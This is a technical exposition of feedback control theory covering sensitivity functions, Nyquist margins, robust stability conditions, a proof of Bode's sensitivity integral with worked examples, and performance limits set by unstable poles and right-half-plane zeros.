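# Performance and robustness trade-offs in feedback control, and what they imply for agents that rely on learned models

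## Feedback loops, sensitivity and model error

Control theory is the study of how to make a system behave as its designers intend by adjusting its inputs. Its central technique is feedback, which means measuring what the system is doing, comparing that with what it should be doing, and acting on the difference. A thermostat, for example, compares the room temperature with the setting and switches the heating on or off. It needs no weather forecast and at most a crude model of the house, because when an open window cools the room, the thermostat detects the drop and turns the heating on.

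Unlike a fixed heating schedule, a feedback controller that reacts strongly to late measurements can turn a small error into a growing oscillation. This can happen on the real system even when the controller works well on a model. Engineers use "performance" to mean how well a controller regulates the system, and "robustness" to mean its ability to keep working when the model is wrong. They have long studied how much of each a designer can have, and parts of that question have exact answers.

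### Black's amplifier

Long-distance telephone lines of the early twentieth century passed each signal through many vacuum-tube amplifiers in series, and small drifts in the gain of each one (its amplification factor) added up. Black (1934), in *Stabilized Feedback Amplifiers*, described a remedy he had developed at Bell Telephone Laboratories. The designer gives the amplifier more gain than it needs, for example 40 decibels more (a factor of 100 in voltage), then removes the excess by feeding the output back against the input. When the supply voltage moved from 240 to 260 volts, the gain of such an amplifier changed by less than 0.01 decibels, whereas that of a conventional amplifier of similar size would have changed by about 0.7 decibels. Distortion also fell by 40 decibels. In a field trial at Morristown, New Jersey, seventy of the new amplifiers operated in series.

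The improvement arises because, with enough excess gain, the overall amplification depends almost entirely on the feedback path. That path can consist of passive components, which hardly drift, so variations in the tubes have little effect. But feedback could also cause "singing", an oscillation that the amplifier sustained by itself, usually at frequencies outside the useful band. To prevent it, Black had to control the timing of signals round the loop far above and below that band.

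### The parts of a loop

The system being controlled, such as an amplifier, aircraft or house, is called the plant, $P$, and the device that computes its input is the controller, $C$. Most of the theory treats both as linear and unchanging in time. If such a system is stable, a sinusoidal input eventually produces a sinusoidal output of the same frequency, scaled and shifted in time. The plant's transfer function describes this effect at each frequency $\omega$ with one complex number, $P(j\omega)$, whose magnitude is the scaling and whose angle is the shift, expressed as a phase.

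A transfer function written as a formula in a variable $s$, such as $1/(s-1)$, also describes motion that is not sinusoidal. A pole is a value of $s$ at which the formula becomes infinite, and a pole at $p$ contributes a term $e^{pt}$ to the system's free motion. If the real part of $p$ is positive, that term grows and the system is unstable, meaning that a bounded input can produce an unbounded output. A balanced broomstick has such a pole. A zero is a value of $s$ at which the formula equals 0. Zeros with positive real part also cause problems, because the output often starts off in the wrong direction, as a reversing car's sideways velocity does when the driver turns the wheel.

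Feedback moves a system's poles. The loop transfer function $L = PC$ describes how a sinusoid changes in one trip through the controller $C$ and the plant $P$. The closed-loop poles are the solutions of $1 + L(s) = 0$. For the unstable plant $1/(s-1)$ and a controller that multiplies the error by $k$, the solution is $s = 1-k$, so any $k$ above 1 stabilizes the closed loop.

Looking only at the response to commands can mislead. *Feedback Fundamentals* (Åström, 2020) pairs the same plant with the controller $(s-1)/s$, whose zero algebraically cancels the unstable pole. The response to a command looks perfect, but the effect of a small disturbance at the plant's input grows exponentially, because the unstable mode is still there and the controller cannot stabilize it.

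### Sensitivity

Suppose the loop receives a command $r$, a disturbance $d$ that adds to the plant's output, and sensor noise $n$. The controller acts on the difference between the command and the noisy measurement, so $y = PC(r - y - n) + d$. Solving for the output gives

$$y = Tr + Sd - Tn, \qquad S = \frac{1}{1+L}, \qquad T = \frac{L}{1+L}.$$

$S$ is the sensitivity function and $T$ the complementary sensitivity. Adding them gives $(1+L)/(1+L)$, so at every frequency

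$$S + T = 1.$$

To suppress disturbances at some frequency, the designer makes the loop gain $L$ large there, which makes $S$ small and $T$ close to 1. The output then follows commands closely, but it also follows sensor noise, because the loop responds to measurement errors as if they were real changes in the output. Chen's *Essentials of Control Systems* derives this trade-off directly, showing that rejecting disturbances requires a loop gain far above 1, while rejecting noise requires one far below 1. The usual compromise is high gain at low frequencies, where commands and disturbances mostly lie, and low gain at high frequencies, where noise and modelling errors dominate.

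The name "sensitivity" comes from a different property of the same function. Ask how much the closed-loop response $T$ changes when the plant changes slightly. Differentiating $T = PC/(1+PC)$ with respect to $P$ gives $C/(1+PC)^2$, and therefore

$$\frac{dT/T}{dP/P} = \frac{C}{(1+PC)^2}\cdot\frac{1+PC}{C} = \frac{1}{1+PC} = S.$$

So feedback scales a disturbance and a small relative error in the model by the same factor. Black's measurements are consistent with this. With 40 decibels of surplus gain, $|S|$ is about 1/100, which should reduce a drift of 0.7 decibels to 0.007.

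Lecture slides from Lund University (2018) give an exact version that also holds for large errors. A relative plant error $\Delta$ changes the output by the relative amount $S_0\Delta$, where $S_0$ is the sensitivity of the real loop, not the modeled one. The distinction hardly matters when the gain is high. With $L = 100$, a plant 20 percent stronger than the model shifts $T$ by about 0.17 percent. The distinction matters more if $L = -0.8$ at some frequency, which can happen in a stable loop. The nominal $S$ is then 5, which predicts that a plant 10 percent stronger than the model will shift the response by 50 percent. The actual shift is 83 percent, because the error also raises the real sensitivity to 8.3. Where a loop is already sensitive, the nominal sensitivity therefore underestimates the effect of errors that move $L$ closer to $-1$.

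### Distance from instability

Both $S$ and $T$ have $1+L$ in the denominator, so both become large when $L$ comes near $-1$. If $L$ equals $-1$ at some frequency, a sinusoid at that frequency returns from the loop with the same amplitude and the opposite sign. The subtraction at the controller's input flips the sign again, so the oscillation sustains itself with no external input.

Black at first suspected that an amplifier would oscillate whenever a signal returned in phase and at least as strong as it started. His experiments contradicted this, so he took the problem to his colleague Harry Nyquist, whose *Regeneration Theory* (1932) gave the criterion that engineers still use. The criterion uses the curve that $L(j\omega)$ traces in the complex plane over all positive and negative frequencies. The loop is stable exactly when the curve avoids the point $-1$ and encircles it counterclockwise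 once for each unstable pole of the plant and controller. If neither has an unstable pole, the curve must not encircle $-1$ at all. An engineer who lacks the system's equations can often measure the curve by feeding in sinusoids with the loop open (Encyclopedia of Mathematics, *Nyquist criterion*).

How close the curve comes to $-1$ then says how much model error the loop can absorb. The gain margin is the factor by which the loop gain can rise before the curve hits $-1$, and the phase margin is the extra phase lag that has the same effect. Each of them assumes that the other quantity stays put, and real errors need not be so considerate. Consider

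$$L(s) = \frac{0.38\,(s^2+0.1s+0.55)}{s(s+1)(s^2+0.06s+0.5)}.$$

The loop's gain alone can rise more than two-hundredfold without instability, and its phase margin is a comfortable 70 degrees. Yet a 24 percent gain increase combined with 12 degrees of extra phase lag puts the Nyquist curve on $-1$, the edge of instability. Designers can check such combinations with disk margins, which *An Introduction to Disk Margins* (2020) presents as a measure of tolerance to simultaneous changes in gain and phase.

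A simpler safeguard is to measure the distance from $-1$ to the curve directly. At frequency $\omega$ this distance is $|1+L(j\omega)|$, which equals $1/|S(j\omega)|$. If $M_s$ is the largest value of $|S|$ over all frequencies, the closest approach is $1/M_s$. The loop above has an $M_s$ of about 3.7, so its curve comes within about 0.27 of $-1$, which its gain and phase margins don't show.

Knowing $M_s$ puts a floor under both classical margins, because the curve has to stay outside a disk of radius $1/M_s$ around $-1$. Take $M_s = 2$, so that the radius is one half. The curve can cross the real axis between $-1$ and 0 no further left than $-1/2$, and the gain can therefore double before trouble starts. For the phase, a point on the unit circle at angle $\varphi$ from $-1$ lies at distance $2\sin(\varphi/2)$ from it. That distance must be at least one half, so $\varphi$ is at least $2\arcsin(1/4)$,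 or 28.96 degrees. In general

$$\text{gain margin} \ge \frac{M_s}{M_s-1}, \qquad \text{phase margin} \ge 2\arcsin\frac{1}{2M_s}.$$

A loop around an unstable plant also has a minimum gain, below which the feedback is too weak to stabilize the plant. For such a loop, $M_s = 2$ guarantees that it stays stable as the gain falls to two thirds of its design value.

These are lower bounds, and the actual margins may be much larger. Jared Grauer, an engineer at NASA's Langley Research Center, stresses that no pair of gain and phase margins sets an upper bound on $M_s$. His paper *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral* gives the usual flight-control requirements as 6 decibels of gain margin (a factor of 2) and 45 degrees of phase margin. An $M_s$ of 2 guarantees approximately the required gain margin, but guaranteeing the phase margin requires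 an $M_s$ of at most about 1.31. A loop that meets this limit amplifies disturbances by at most about 31 percent at any frequency.

### Designing for a set of plants

Margins describe how much error a loop tolerates without saying how much error to expect. Doyle, Francis and Tannenbaum (1990), in *Feedback Control Theory*, make the expected error part of the problem. They replace the single model $P$ with a set of plants whose relative error at each frequency is at most $|W(j\omega)|$. The weight $W$ usually grows with frequency, because fast dynamics are the hardest to model. A controller has robust stability if it stabilizes every plant in the set, and the condition for this is short:

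$$|W(j\omega)\,T(j\omega)| < 1 \quad \text{at every frequency.}$$

The proof rests on one identity. Write the true plant as $(1+\Delta W)P$, where $\Delta$ is an unknown stable transfer function of magnitude at most 1. Then

$$1 + (1+\Delta W)L = (1+L)(1+\Delta W T).$$

If $|WT|$ stays below 1 at every frequency, the last factor stays inside a disk around 1 that excludes zero, so it cannot encircle zero. The true curve then encircles $-1$ as many times as the nominal one, and the true loop is also stable. If $|WT|$ reaches 1 at some frequency, some $\Delta$ in the set makes the factor zero there and destabilizes the loop. The argument is valid only if the nominal loop is stable and the model has the same unstable poles as the real plant.

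The test allows a relative model error of up to $1/|T|$ at each frequency. Where the loop gain is high, $T$ is near 1, so the model can be wrong by nearly 100 percent. If the error could be larger than that at some frequency, the designer has to bring $|T|$ below 1 there and give up tight control. This is one reason real loops have a limited available bandwidth, a frequency beyond which nobody can trust them to behave as designed.

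Robustness sometimes requires more aggressive control. One of the plants in Doyle and colleagues is $k/(s-2)$, where the designer knows only that $k$ lies between 0.1 and 10. With the midpoint 5.05 as the nominal value, $W$ is 4.95/5.05, so $|T|$ must stay below 1.02. For a controller that multiplies the error by a constant $c$, this condition simplifies to $c > 20$. The same bound follows directly from the weakest plant, with $k = 0.1$. Its closed-loop pole is at $2 - 0.1c$, which is negative only when $c$ exceeds 20, so a small $c$ may look cautious but would leave this plant unstable.

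The test was exact in that example, but the set often contains plants that could never exist. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Lectures on Dynamic Systems* calls a method conservative to the extent that this happens, since the designer gives up performance to protect against impossible errors. In another example from Doyle and colleagues, the simple weight $0.21s/(0.1s+1)$ covers an unknown delay of up to 0.1 seconds. The weight reaches 100 percent error at about 5.4 radians per second, but the longest delay causes that much error only at about 10.5, so a designer who relies on the weight starts reducing feedback at about half the frequency.

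Staying stable is a low bar, of course. Let a second weight $W_1$ express how small the error should be, so that the specification is $|W_1S| < 1$. Meeting it for the model alone is nominal performance. Meeting it for every plant in the set, while keeping all of them stable, is robust performance, and the exact condition is

$$|W_1S| + |WT| < 1 \quad \text{at every frequency.}$$

A loop can pass the separate tests for nominal performance and robust stability and still violate the performance specification for some plants in the set. If both terms equal 0.6 at some frequency, the loop passes both tests there, but the worst plant has a weighted error of $0.6/(1-0.6) = 1.5$, which is 50% above the specified limit.

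Because $S + T = 1$, the magnitudes $|S|$ and $|T|$ always sum to at least 1. No controller can therefore satisfy the condition at a frequency where both weights are 1 or more, so no controller can be guaranteed to reduce errors at a frequency where the model may be 100 percent wrong. H-infinity synthesis searches for controllers that meet conditions of this kind. The constraint applies to each frequency separately, while Bode's integral links the frequencies.

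### Kinds of evidence

The evidence about these trade-offs comes in several forms, which do not carry equal weight. A theorem covers every controller that meets its conditions, including those not yet invented, but does not apply to systems outside those conditions. A counterexample can disprove a general guarantee with a single loop, but it does not show how common such loops are in practice. Computed designs show what is achievable for a particular model and description of its errors, but when a search fails, the search method may be at fault. Field records can show whether a limit matters in hardware. Grauer recounts that the X-29, an experimental aircraft with forward-swept wings, needed relief from the standard robustness requirements, but a real project also has budgets, deadlines and other engineering problems, and separating their effects takes work. Biologists studying regulation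 in living systems have no specification to consult, so they have to infer both the loop and its purpose. Learning experiments show how particular algorithms performed in particular environments. They can reveal a failure or a workable compromise, but without a theorem they cannot show that a better algorithm would have met the same limit.

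## Proof that sensitivity cannot be reduced at every frequency

In the 1940s Hendrik Bode, a colleague of Black and Nyquist at Bell Telephone Laboratories, found that a designer cannot choose $|S|$ at one frequency independently of its values at the others. For a broad class of loops, the integral of the logarithm of $|S|$ over all frequencies is a fixed number, whatever the controller. When the plant and the controller are both stable, that number is zero. Feedback that reduces sensitivity in one band must then increase it in another, and a better controller can only change where the increase occurs and how high it peaks.

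### The theorem

Take a linear, time-invariant loop with one input and one output. Suppose that the closed loop is stable, that no unstable pole cancels against a zero between controller and plant, and that $L(s)$ falls at least as fast as $1/s^2$ when $s$ is large. Then

$$\int_0^\infty \ln|S(j\omega)|\,d\omega = \pi\sum_i \operatorname{Re}(p_i),$$

where the $p_i$ are the unstable poles of $L$. An unstable pole in the controller counts in the same way as one in the plant. Bode himself was writing about amplifiers. Seron, Braslavsky and Goodwin (1997), in *Fundamental Limitations in Filtering and Control*, credit Isaac Horowitz with interpreting the result for control systems in the 1960s, and Freudenberg and Looze with extending it to unstable loops in 1985.

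The logarithm of $|S|$ is negative where feedback attenuates disturbances and positive where it amplifies them. For a stable $L$, the negative and positive areas are equal in size. Halving $|S|$ over a band 1 rad/s wide creates a negative area of $\ln 2$, about 0.69, which the designer can balance by doubling $|S|$ over another 1 rad/s or by raising it 7 percent over 10 rad/s. Engineers call this the waterbed effect, since pressing a waterbed down in one place makes it rise in another. The areas match only on a linear frequency axis. The logarithmic axis that engineers normally use compresses high frequencies, so the area of amplification looks smaller than it is.

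An unstable pole at $p$ makes the trade-off worse, because the amplified area then exceeds the attenuated area by $\pi p$. Stein (2003), the published version of a 1989 lecture, compares the designer to a ditch digger, who can move dirt but never get rid of it. In this analogy, the extra area from an unstable pole is additional dirt that was there before the designer started.

### The proof

The proof treats $S$ as a function of the complex variable $s$ and applies Cauchy's integral theorem to $\ln S$. If a function is analytic (differentiable in the complex sense) on and inside a closed curve, its integral around that curve is zero.

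Suppose first that $L$ has no unstable poles. The closed loop is stable, so $S$ has no poles in the right half-plane. It has no zeros there either, since $S = 1/(1+L)$ is zero only where $L$ has a pole. Therefore $\ln S$ is analytic throughout the right half-plane.

We integrate $\ln S$ along a curve that runs up the imaginary axis from $-jR$ to $jR$ and returns along a semicircle of radius $R$ through the right half-plane. On the semicircle $L$ is small, so $\ln S = -\ln(1+L) \approx -L$. If $L$ falls as $1/s^2$, its size there is at most $c/R^2$ for some constant $c$. The semicircle has length $\pi R$, so its contribution is at most about $\pi c/R$, which vanishes as $R$ grows.

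That leaves the imaginary axis, whose contribution must therefore be zero as well. The real part of $\ln S(j\omega)$ is $\ln|S(j\omega)|$, which takes the same value at $\omega$ and $-\omega$. The imaginary part is the phase of $S$, which has opposite signs at $\omega$ and $-\omega$ and cancels. What remains is

$$2j\int_0^\infty \ln|S(j\omega)|\,d\omega = 0.$$

This argument fails at one step if $L$ has an unstable pole at a real value $p$. $S$ is zero at $p$, so $\ln S$ is infinite there and the curve has to avoid that point. Chen (2023), in *Proofs of Bode's Integral Theorem*, adds a detour that leaves the imaginary axis at the origin, follows the lower side of the real axis to $p$, goes round $p$ and returns along the upper side. The contributions from $\ln|S|$ cancel because it has the same value on both sides and the curve follows them in opposite directions. The phases do not cancel,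 because going once round $p$ changes the phase of $s-p$ by $2\pi$. Along a cut of length $p$, this phase difference contributes $-2\pi jp$. The total must be zero, so the imaginary axis contributes $+2\pi jp$, and dividing by $2j$ gives $\pi p$.

For a complex pole, the cut runs horizontally from the imaginary axis to the pole, so its length is the real part of the pole. This is why only the real part appears in the theorem.

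The roll-off condition matters only on the large semicircle. If $L$ falls as $K/s$ and no faster, the integrand shrinks as $1/R$ while the path grows as $R$, so the semicircle leaves behind a finite amount. Keeping it gives the more general formula

$$\int_0^\infty \ln|S(j\omega)|\,d\omega = \pi\sum_i \operatorname{Re}(p_i) - \frac{\pi K}{2}, \qquad K = \lim_{s\to\infty} sL(s).$$

A loop of this kind can have more attenuation than amplification. But Seron and colleagues prove that adding a pure delay in series, however short, removes the extra term, so the original theorem holds again. A delay of $\tau$ multiplies $L$ by $e^{-s\tau}$, which shrinks so quickly inside the right half-plane that the semicircle contributes nothing.

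### Two loops with the same gain

Consider a plant with a single lag under proportional control, $L = k/(s+1)$. Here

$$S = \frac{s+1}{s+1+k}, \qquad |S(j\omega)|^2 = \frac{1+\omega^2}{(1+k)^2+\omega^2}.$$

The denominator is larger than the numerator for every positive $k$, so $|S|$ is below 1 at every frequency and there is no waterbed effect. Since $K = k$, the integral is $-\pi k/2$. (Seron and colleagues use the same example and state the value as $-k$, but their theorem gives $-\pi k/2$.) On the Nyquist plot, $k/(1+j\omega)$ always has a positive real part, so the curve stays more than 1 unit away from the point $-1$.

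$|S|$ can be below 1 at every frequency even when the plant is unstable. For the plant $1/(s-1)$ with gain $k$, the integral of $\ln|S|$ over positive frequencies is $\pi - \pi k/2$. At $k = 2$, $|S|$ is 1 at every frequency, and at higher gains it is below 1 at every frequency.

The trouble is that no physical loop goes on behaving like $k/(s+1)$ indefinitely. Motors, sensors and computers all add lag of their own. Set $k = 9$ and give the stable loop a second lag ten times faster than the first:

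$$L = \frac{9}{(s+1)(0.1s+1)}, \qquad S = \frac{s^2+11s+10}{s^2+11s+100}.$$

At zero frequency nothing has changed, and $S$ is 0.1 with or without the second lag. At higher frequencies, writing $x = \omega^2$,

$$|S|^2 = \frac{x^2+101x+100}{x^2-79x+10000}.$$

This equals 1 at $x = 55$, or 7.4 rad/s. Setting its derivative to zero gives $x^2 - 110x - 5655 = 0$, whose positive root is about 148.2, so $|S|$ reaches its peak of 1.35 at 12.2 rad/s. The attenuated area below 7.4 rad/s and the amplified area above it are both about 7.2. About 31 percent of the amplified area lies above 40 rad/s, where $|S|$ never exceeds 1.06.

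### The same integral in terms of speed

Emami-Naeini and de Roover (2019), in *Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints*, think that the usual proofs hide the meaning of the result. They avoid contour integration altogether. For a rational loop, $S$ is a ratio of two products, with the open-loop poles $p_i$ in the numerator and the closed-loop poles $\tilde p_i$ in the denominator. Each factor has an elementary integral, and for a stable $L$ the sum comes to

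$$\int_0^\infty \ln|S(j\omega)|\,d\omega = \frac{\pi}{2}\sum_i\left(\tilde p_i - p_i\right).$$

If $L$ is unstable, its unstable poles $p_i$ add $\pi\sum\operatorname{Re}(p_i)$ to the right-hand side. Motion dies out faster when its pole is further to the left, so Emami-Naeini and de Roover interpret the right-hand side as the difference in speed between the closed loop and the open loop. Net attenuation is possible only if feedback makes the system faster in this sense.

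Both worked loops fit the formula. With one lag and a gain of 9, feedback moves the pole from $-1$ to $-10$, and the integral is $-9\pi/2$. With two lags, feedback moves the poles from $-1$ and $-10$ to $-5.5 \pm 8.35j$. Their sum is $-11$ before and after feedback, so the integral is zero. The integral is zero for every loop that falls as $1/s^2$, because feedback leaves the sum of the poles unchanged.

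This explanation is appealing, but "speed" has to mean the sum of all the poles. An engineer would normally say that the two-lag loop did become faster, since its slowest motion used to decay as $e^{-t}$ and now decays as $e^{-5.5t}$. The faster response came with less damping, as the complex poles show.

A negative integral also doesn't rule out amplification. One of Emami-Naeini and de Roover's examples is $L = (s+1)/s^2$, which falls only as $1/s$ and has an integral of $-\pi/2$. Its sensitivity still exceeds 1 at every frequency above 1 rad/s and peaks at 1.15 at about 1.4 rad/s. Showing that a loop amplifies nothing requires checking $|S|$ itself.

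Digital controllers have their own version of the theorem. A companion paper by Emami-Naeini and de Roover (2019) gives it as

$$\int_0^{2\pi}\ln|S(e^{j\omega})|\,d\omega = 2\pi\sum_i \ln|p_i|,$$

where the sum covers the poles of $L$ outside the unit circle (the unstable ones in discrete time) and the loop must contain at least one sample of delay. Frequency here runs over a finite range, so there is no infinite band in which to put the amplification.

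### Spreading the amplification thinly

In continuous time there is such a band, and this is the obvious objection to taking the theorem seriously. Suppose a designer wants $|S| = 0.1$ up to 10 rad/s, which uses an area of $10\ln 10$, or 23. Spread evenly over the next 1,000 rad/s, that area raises $|S|$ by only 2.3 percent. Over a band ten times as wide it would raise it by 0.23 percent. As a matter of mathematics the objection is correct, and Seron and colleagues concede that Bode's integral alone does not force a large peak. (A plant with a right-half-plane zero loses this option even in theory.)

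Stein replies that real equipment has only a finite available bandwidth, $\Omega_a$, because of unmodelled dynamics, sampling, power limits and nonlinearities. To keep $\ln|S|$ at a small constant $\varepsilon$ over a wide band, the Nyquist curve must follow a circle around $-1$ with radius close to $1-\varepsilon$ throughout that band. The loop gain must not only be small there but also decline in a particular way and with the right phase, so the designer has to know how the plant behaves at those frequencies and build a controller that uses this knowledge. Beyond $\Omega_a$, the designer can promise only that the loop gain falls quickly, for example as $1/\omega^2$, and the area under $\ln|S|$ is then small and of uncertain sign.

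The integral constraint holds for the real loop, whether or not it holds for the model. If the hardware does not spread a small increase in sensitivity across high frequencies as planned, the missing area appears at lower frequencies, where the designer did not plan for it.

A simple calculation shows how large the peak has to be. Let $\Omega_1$ be the performance bandwidth, roughly the highest frequency at which the loop performs well, and give $|S|$ an idealized shape:

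$$|S(j\omega)| = \begin{cases} M_s\,\omega/\Omega_1 & \omega \le \Omega_1\\ M_s & \Omega_1 < \omega \le \Omega_a\\ 1 & \omega > \Omega_a.\end{cases}$$

It rises in proportion to frequency, levels off at the peak $M_s$ and returns to 1 at the available bandwidth. Grauer writes out the steps that Stein left to the reader. The rising part contributes

$$\int_0^{\Omega_1}\ln\frac{M_s\,\omega}{\Omega_1}\,d\omega = \Omega_1(\ln M_s - 1),$$

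the level part contributes $(\Omega_a-\Omega_1)\ln M_s$, and everything above $\Omega_a$ contributes nothing. For a plant with one unstable pole $p$ the total must equal $\pi p$, so $\Omega_a\ln M_s - \Omega_1 = \pi p$ and

$$M_s = \exp\left(\frac{\pi p+\Omega_1}{\Omega_a}\right).$$

For $p = 2$, $\Omega_1 = 3$ and $\Omega_a = 20$, all in rad/s, the peak is 1.59, compared with 1.16 for a stable plant with the same bandwidths. If slower hardware reduces $\Omega_a$ to 10, the peak rises to 2.53. Halving the available bandwidth always squares the peak, because it doubles the exponent.

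The formula is an estimate. A flat plateau keeps the peak as low as the area allows, so rounding the corners, as any real controller must, tends to raise the peak. But $|S|$ is not exactly 1 above $\Omega_a$, and a little of the amplified area may lie there, which would lower the peak. The estimate's weak point is the choice of $\Omega_a$, which has no precise definition. Grauer re-examined Stein's application of the method to the X-29 aircraft and found discrepancies in how Stein had arrived at the available bandwidth.

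Seron and colleagues avoid the idealized shape and prove a strict bound. They assume that above a frequency $\omega_c$ the loop gain stays below $\delta(\omega_c/\omega)^{1+m}$, with $\delta$ less than one half and $m$ positive. Where $|L|$ is below one half, $|\ln(1+L)|$ is at most $\tfrac{3}{2}|L|$, so the area above $\omega_c$ is at most $3\delta\omega_c/2m$ in size. If the designer also requires $|S| \le \alpha$ up to $\omega_1$, the rest of the area has to fit between $\omega_1$ and $\omega_c$:

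$$\max_{\omega_1<\omega<\omega_c}\ln|S| \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\omega_c-\omega_1}\left(\pi\sum_i \operatorname{Re}(p_i)+\omega_1\ln\frac{1}{\alpha}-\frac{3\delta\omega_c}{2m}\right).$$

Suppose the designer who wants $|S| = 0.1$ up to 10 rad/s with a stable plant has $\delta = 0.1$ and $m = 1$. The minimum peak is then 1.09 for $\omega_c = 100$, which is hardly a restriction, but it rises to 1.76 for $\omega_c = 40$ and 7.4 for $\omega_c = 20$. The thin-layer objection therefore holds for a loop with plenty of spare bandwidth but fails for one that needs most of the bandwidth it has.

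### Ways of improving control that the integral does not limit

The theorem limits how well a given feedback loop can reject disturbances that are not known or measured in advance. If the command is known in advance, an engineer can pass it through a filter $F$ before it enters the loop, which changes the response from $Tr$ to $TFr$ and leaves $S$ unchanged. The system can therefore track a planned path well even at frequencies where $|S|$ is above 1. Feedforward can also compensate for a disturbance that a sensor detects before it reaches the plant. Both uses of feedforward depend on the model, however, and $S$ still determines how much a small error in the plant model changes the response to the filtered command.

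In Stein's account, the hardware sets the available bandwidth, so redesigning the control law cannot raise it, but a faster actuator or a stiffer structure may.

Another sensor can help even more. An engineer can in principle work out the angle of an inverted pendulum on a cart from the cart's position alone. Seron and colleagues show that the sensitivity of any such estimate must peak at 40 decibels or more, a factor of 100. They conclude that engineers should measure the angle directly. With this result, nobody has to spend months tuning an estimator that cannot work.

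The integral also gives every rad/s the same weight, whether or not disturbances occur there. In the two-lag loop above, feedback cuts a disturbance at 1 rad/s to about a seventh of its size and enlarges one at 12 rad/s by 35 percent. That is an excellent trade if the disturbances are mostly slow drifts. But while moving the amplification to a frequency with little disturbance protects the output from disturbances, it makes the loop less tolerant of model errors at that frequency.

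### A claimed way round the trade-off, using time delays

A motor turning at a steady speed produces the same torque ripple on every revolution, with a fundamental frequency and its harmonics. Repetitive control reduces such repeating disturbances by storing one period of the signal in a time delay and using it to cancel the next. The repetition is rarely exact, so designers want to suppress a band around each harmonic, but widening those bands has usually amplified the frequencies between them or shifted the frequencies that the controller suppresses best. In *Quasiperiodic Disturbance Observer for Wideband Harmonic Suppression*, Muramatsu (2024) proposed a controller that avoids both problems and compared it with conventional methods in position-control experiments.

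A second paper asks how this squares with Bode. Muramatsu (2026), in *The Waterbed Effect on Quasiperiodic Disturbance Observer*, notes that the existing theorems do not apply, because the delays give the loop infinitely many poles on the imaginary axis. He proves a replacement. If $\omega_0$ is the fundamental frequency, $\rho$ the half-width of the band around each harmonic and $\omega_b$ the cutoff of a low-pass filter in the observer, then

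$$\int_0^\infty\ln|S|\,d\omega = -\frac{\pi\omega_b}{2}\tan\frac{\pi\rho}{\omega_0},$$

with the integral taken just to the right of the imaginary axis to avoid the poles. With $\omega_0 = 1$, $\rho = 0.25$ and $\omega_b = 100$ rad/s this is $-157$. Widening the bands makes it more negative, so there is more attenuation in total and no compensating amplification.

The paper's subtitle speaks of avoiding the trade-off "with time delays", but the delays are not the source of the negative integral. The loop transfer function is

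$$L(s) = k\,\frac{1+\Phi(s)}{1-\Phi(s)}\cdot\frac{\omega_b}{s+\omega_b}, \qquad k = \tan\frac{\pi\rho}{\omega_0},$$

where $\Phi$ contains all the delays. On the large semicircle of the proof $\Phi$ vanishes, and $L$ falls as $k\omega_b/s$. The assumption that fails is therefore the $1/s^2$ roll-off. Deleting the delays altogether, by setting $\Phi = 0$, leaves $k\omega_b/(s+\omega_b)$. This is the one-lag loop from earlier with a different frequency scale, and its integral is $-\pi k\omega_b/2$, exactly the same number.

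The delays determine which frequencies are attenuated most. For $k = 1$, $|S|$ would be near one half at all low frequencies without the delays, but with them it is close to 0 at each harmonic and close to 1 midway between harmonics. This is also a waterbed effect, as Muramatsu points out, but it occurs entirely below $|S| = 1$.

The negative integral does not by itself keep $|S|$ at or below 1. Muramatsu adds a condition on phase. If the phase of $L$ stays within 90 degrees of zero, the real part of $L$ is not negative, so $|1+L|$ is at least 1 and $|S|$ is at most 1. Meeting this condition requires $\omega_b$ to be far above $\omega_a$, the frequency up to which the observer suppresses harmonics. When he set $\omega_b$ below $\omega_a$, the integral was still negative, but $|S|$ repeatedly rose above 1 between harmonics, amplifying disturbances at those frequencies.

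The loop can fall only as $1/s$, even though a physical plant has lags of its own, because the observer contains an inverse of the nominal model, which cancels the plant's dynamics and leaves only the filter. This cancellation requires a plant without poles or zeros in the right half-plane and a model that is accurate far above the frequencies of interest. If the true plant differs from the model by the factor $1+\Delta$, the true loop is $(1+\Delta)L$. Provided the loop remains stable, one unmodelled lag in $\Delta$, which restores the $1/s^2$ roll-off, or one unmodelled delay in series makes the sensitivity integral zero again.

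The digital version has a similar gap. Its integral is negative only because the modelled loop responds to a measurement within the same sampling instant. A real plant with inertia, driven by an input that changes once per sample, cannot respond until the next sample. With that delay, the integral is zero by the discrete theorem. Muramatsu lists the effect of discretization as an open problem.

None of this contradicts the experiments, because the increase in sensitivity at other frequencies could be hard to notice. In the main example, the observer suppresses harmonics up to 10 rad/s and samples every millisecond, so the digital loop operates up to about 3,140 rad/s. Spreading an area of 157 evenly over 2,500 rad/s of that range would raise $|S|$ by only 6 or 7 percent. A designer can spread the increase this thinly if the hardware stays predictable at frequencies hundreds of times higher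 than those the observer suppresses.

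## Bounds set by unstable poles, right-half-plane zeros and delays

A right-half-plane zero in the plant prevents the designer from spreading the amplification thinly over a very wide band. Unstable poles and time delays impose their own limits, and a plant that combines an unstable pole with such a zero or a delay can be impossible to control in practice even though a stabilizing controller exists in theory. The bounds can be derived in a few lines of algebra because stability alone fixes the value of $S$ at certain points.

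### Two values that every stable loop shares

Suppose that the plant has a zero at $z$ in the right half-plane, so $P(z) = 0$. Then $L(z) = P(z)C(z)$ is also zero, unless the controller has an unstable pole at exactly the same point. Such a cancellation would leave a hidden growing mode, as in Åström's cancelled-pole example. The course notes *Limitations for SISO systems* draw the consequence. Every controller that really stabilizes the loop gives $L(z) = 0$, and therefore

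$$S(z) = 1, \qquad T(z) = 0.$$

At an unstable pole $p$ the controller cannot have a cancelling zero, so $L(p)$ is infinite and

$$S(p) = 0, \qquad T(p) = 1.$$

These points lie off the imaginary axis, so they do not correspond to frequencies. $S(z)$ describes how feedback changes a disturbance that grows as $e^{zt}$. The plant does not pass inputs of that form to its output, so the controller cannot change the disturbance.

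### The smallest possible peak

The maximum modulus principle connects these values to real frequencies. If a transfer function is stable, its magnitude at any point in the right half-plane is no greater than its largest magnitude on the imaginary axis. Since $S(z) = 1$, this gives only the trivial bound that the peak of $|S|$ is at least 1.

The result becomes much stronger if the plant also has an unstable pole. For real $p$, define

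$$\tilde S(s) = S(s)\,\frac{s+p}{s-p}.$$

The new factor has a pole at $p$, but $S$ is zero there, so $\tilde S$ is still stable. The factor has magnitude 1 everywhere on the imaginary axis, so $\tilde S$ and $S$ have the same peak. At $z$, where $S = 1$, the magnitude of $\tilde S$ is $|(z+p)/(z-p)|$. Hence

$$M_s = \max_\omega |S(j\omega)| \;\ge\; \left|\frac{z+p}{z-p}\right|.$$

Swapping the roles of $z$ and $p$ in the same argument gives the same bound for the peak of $|T|$. For a plant with several unstable poles, Schuster (2025, *Multivariable Robust Control*) multiplies together one such factor per pole.

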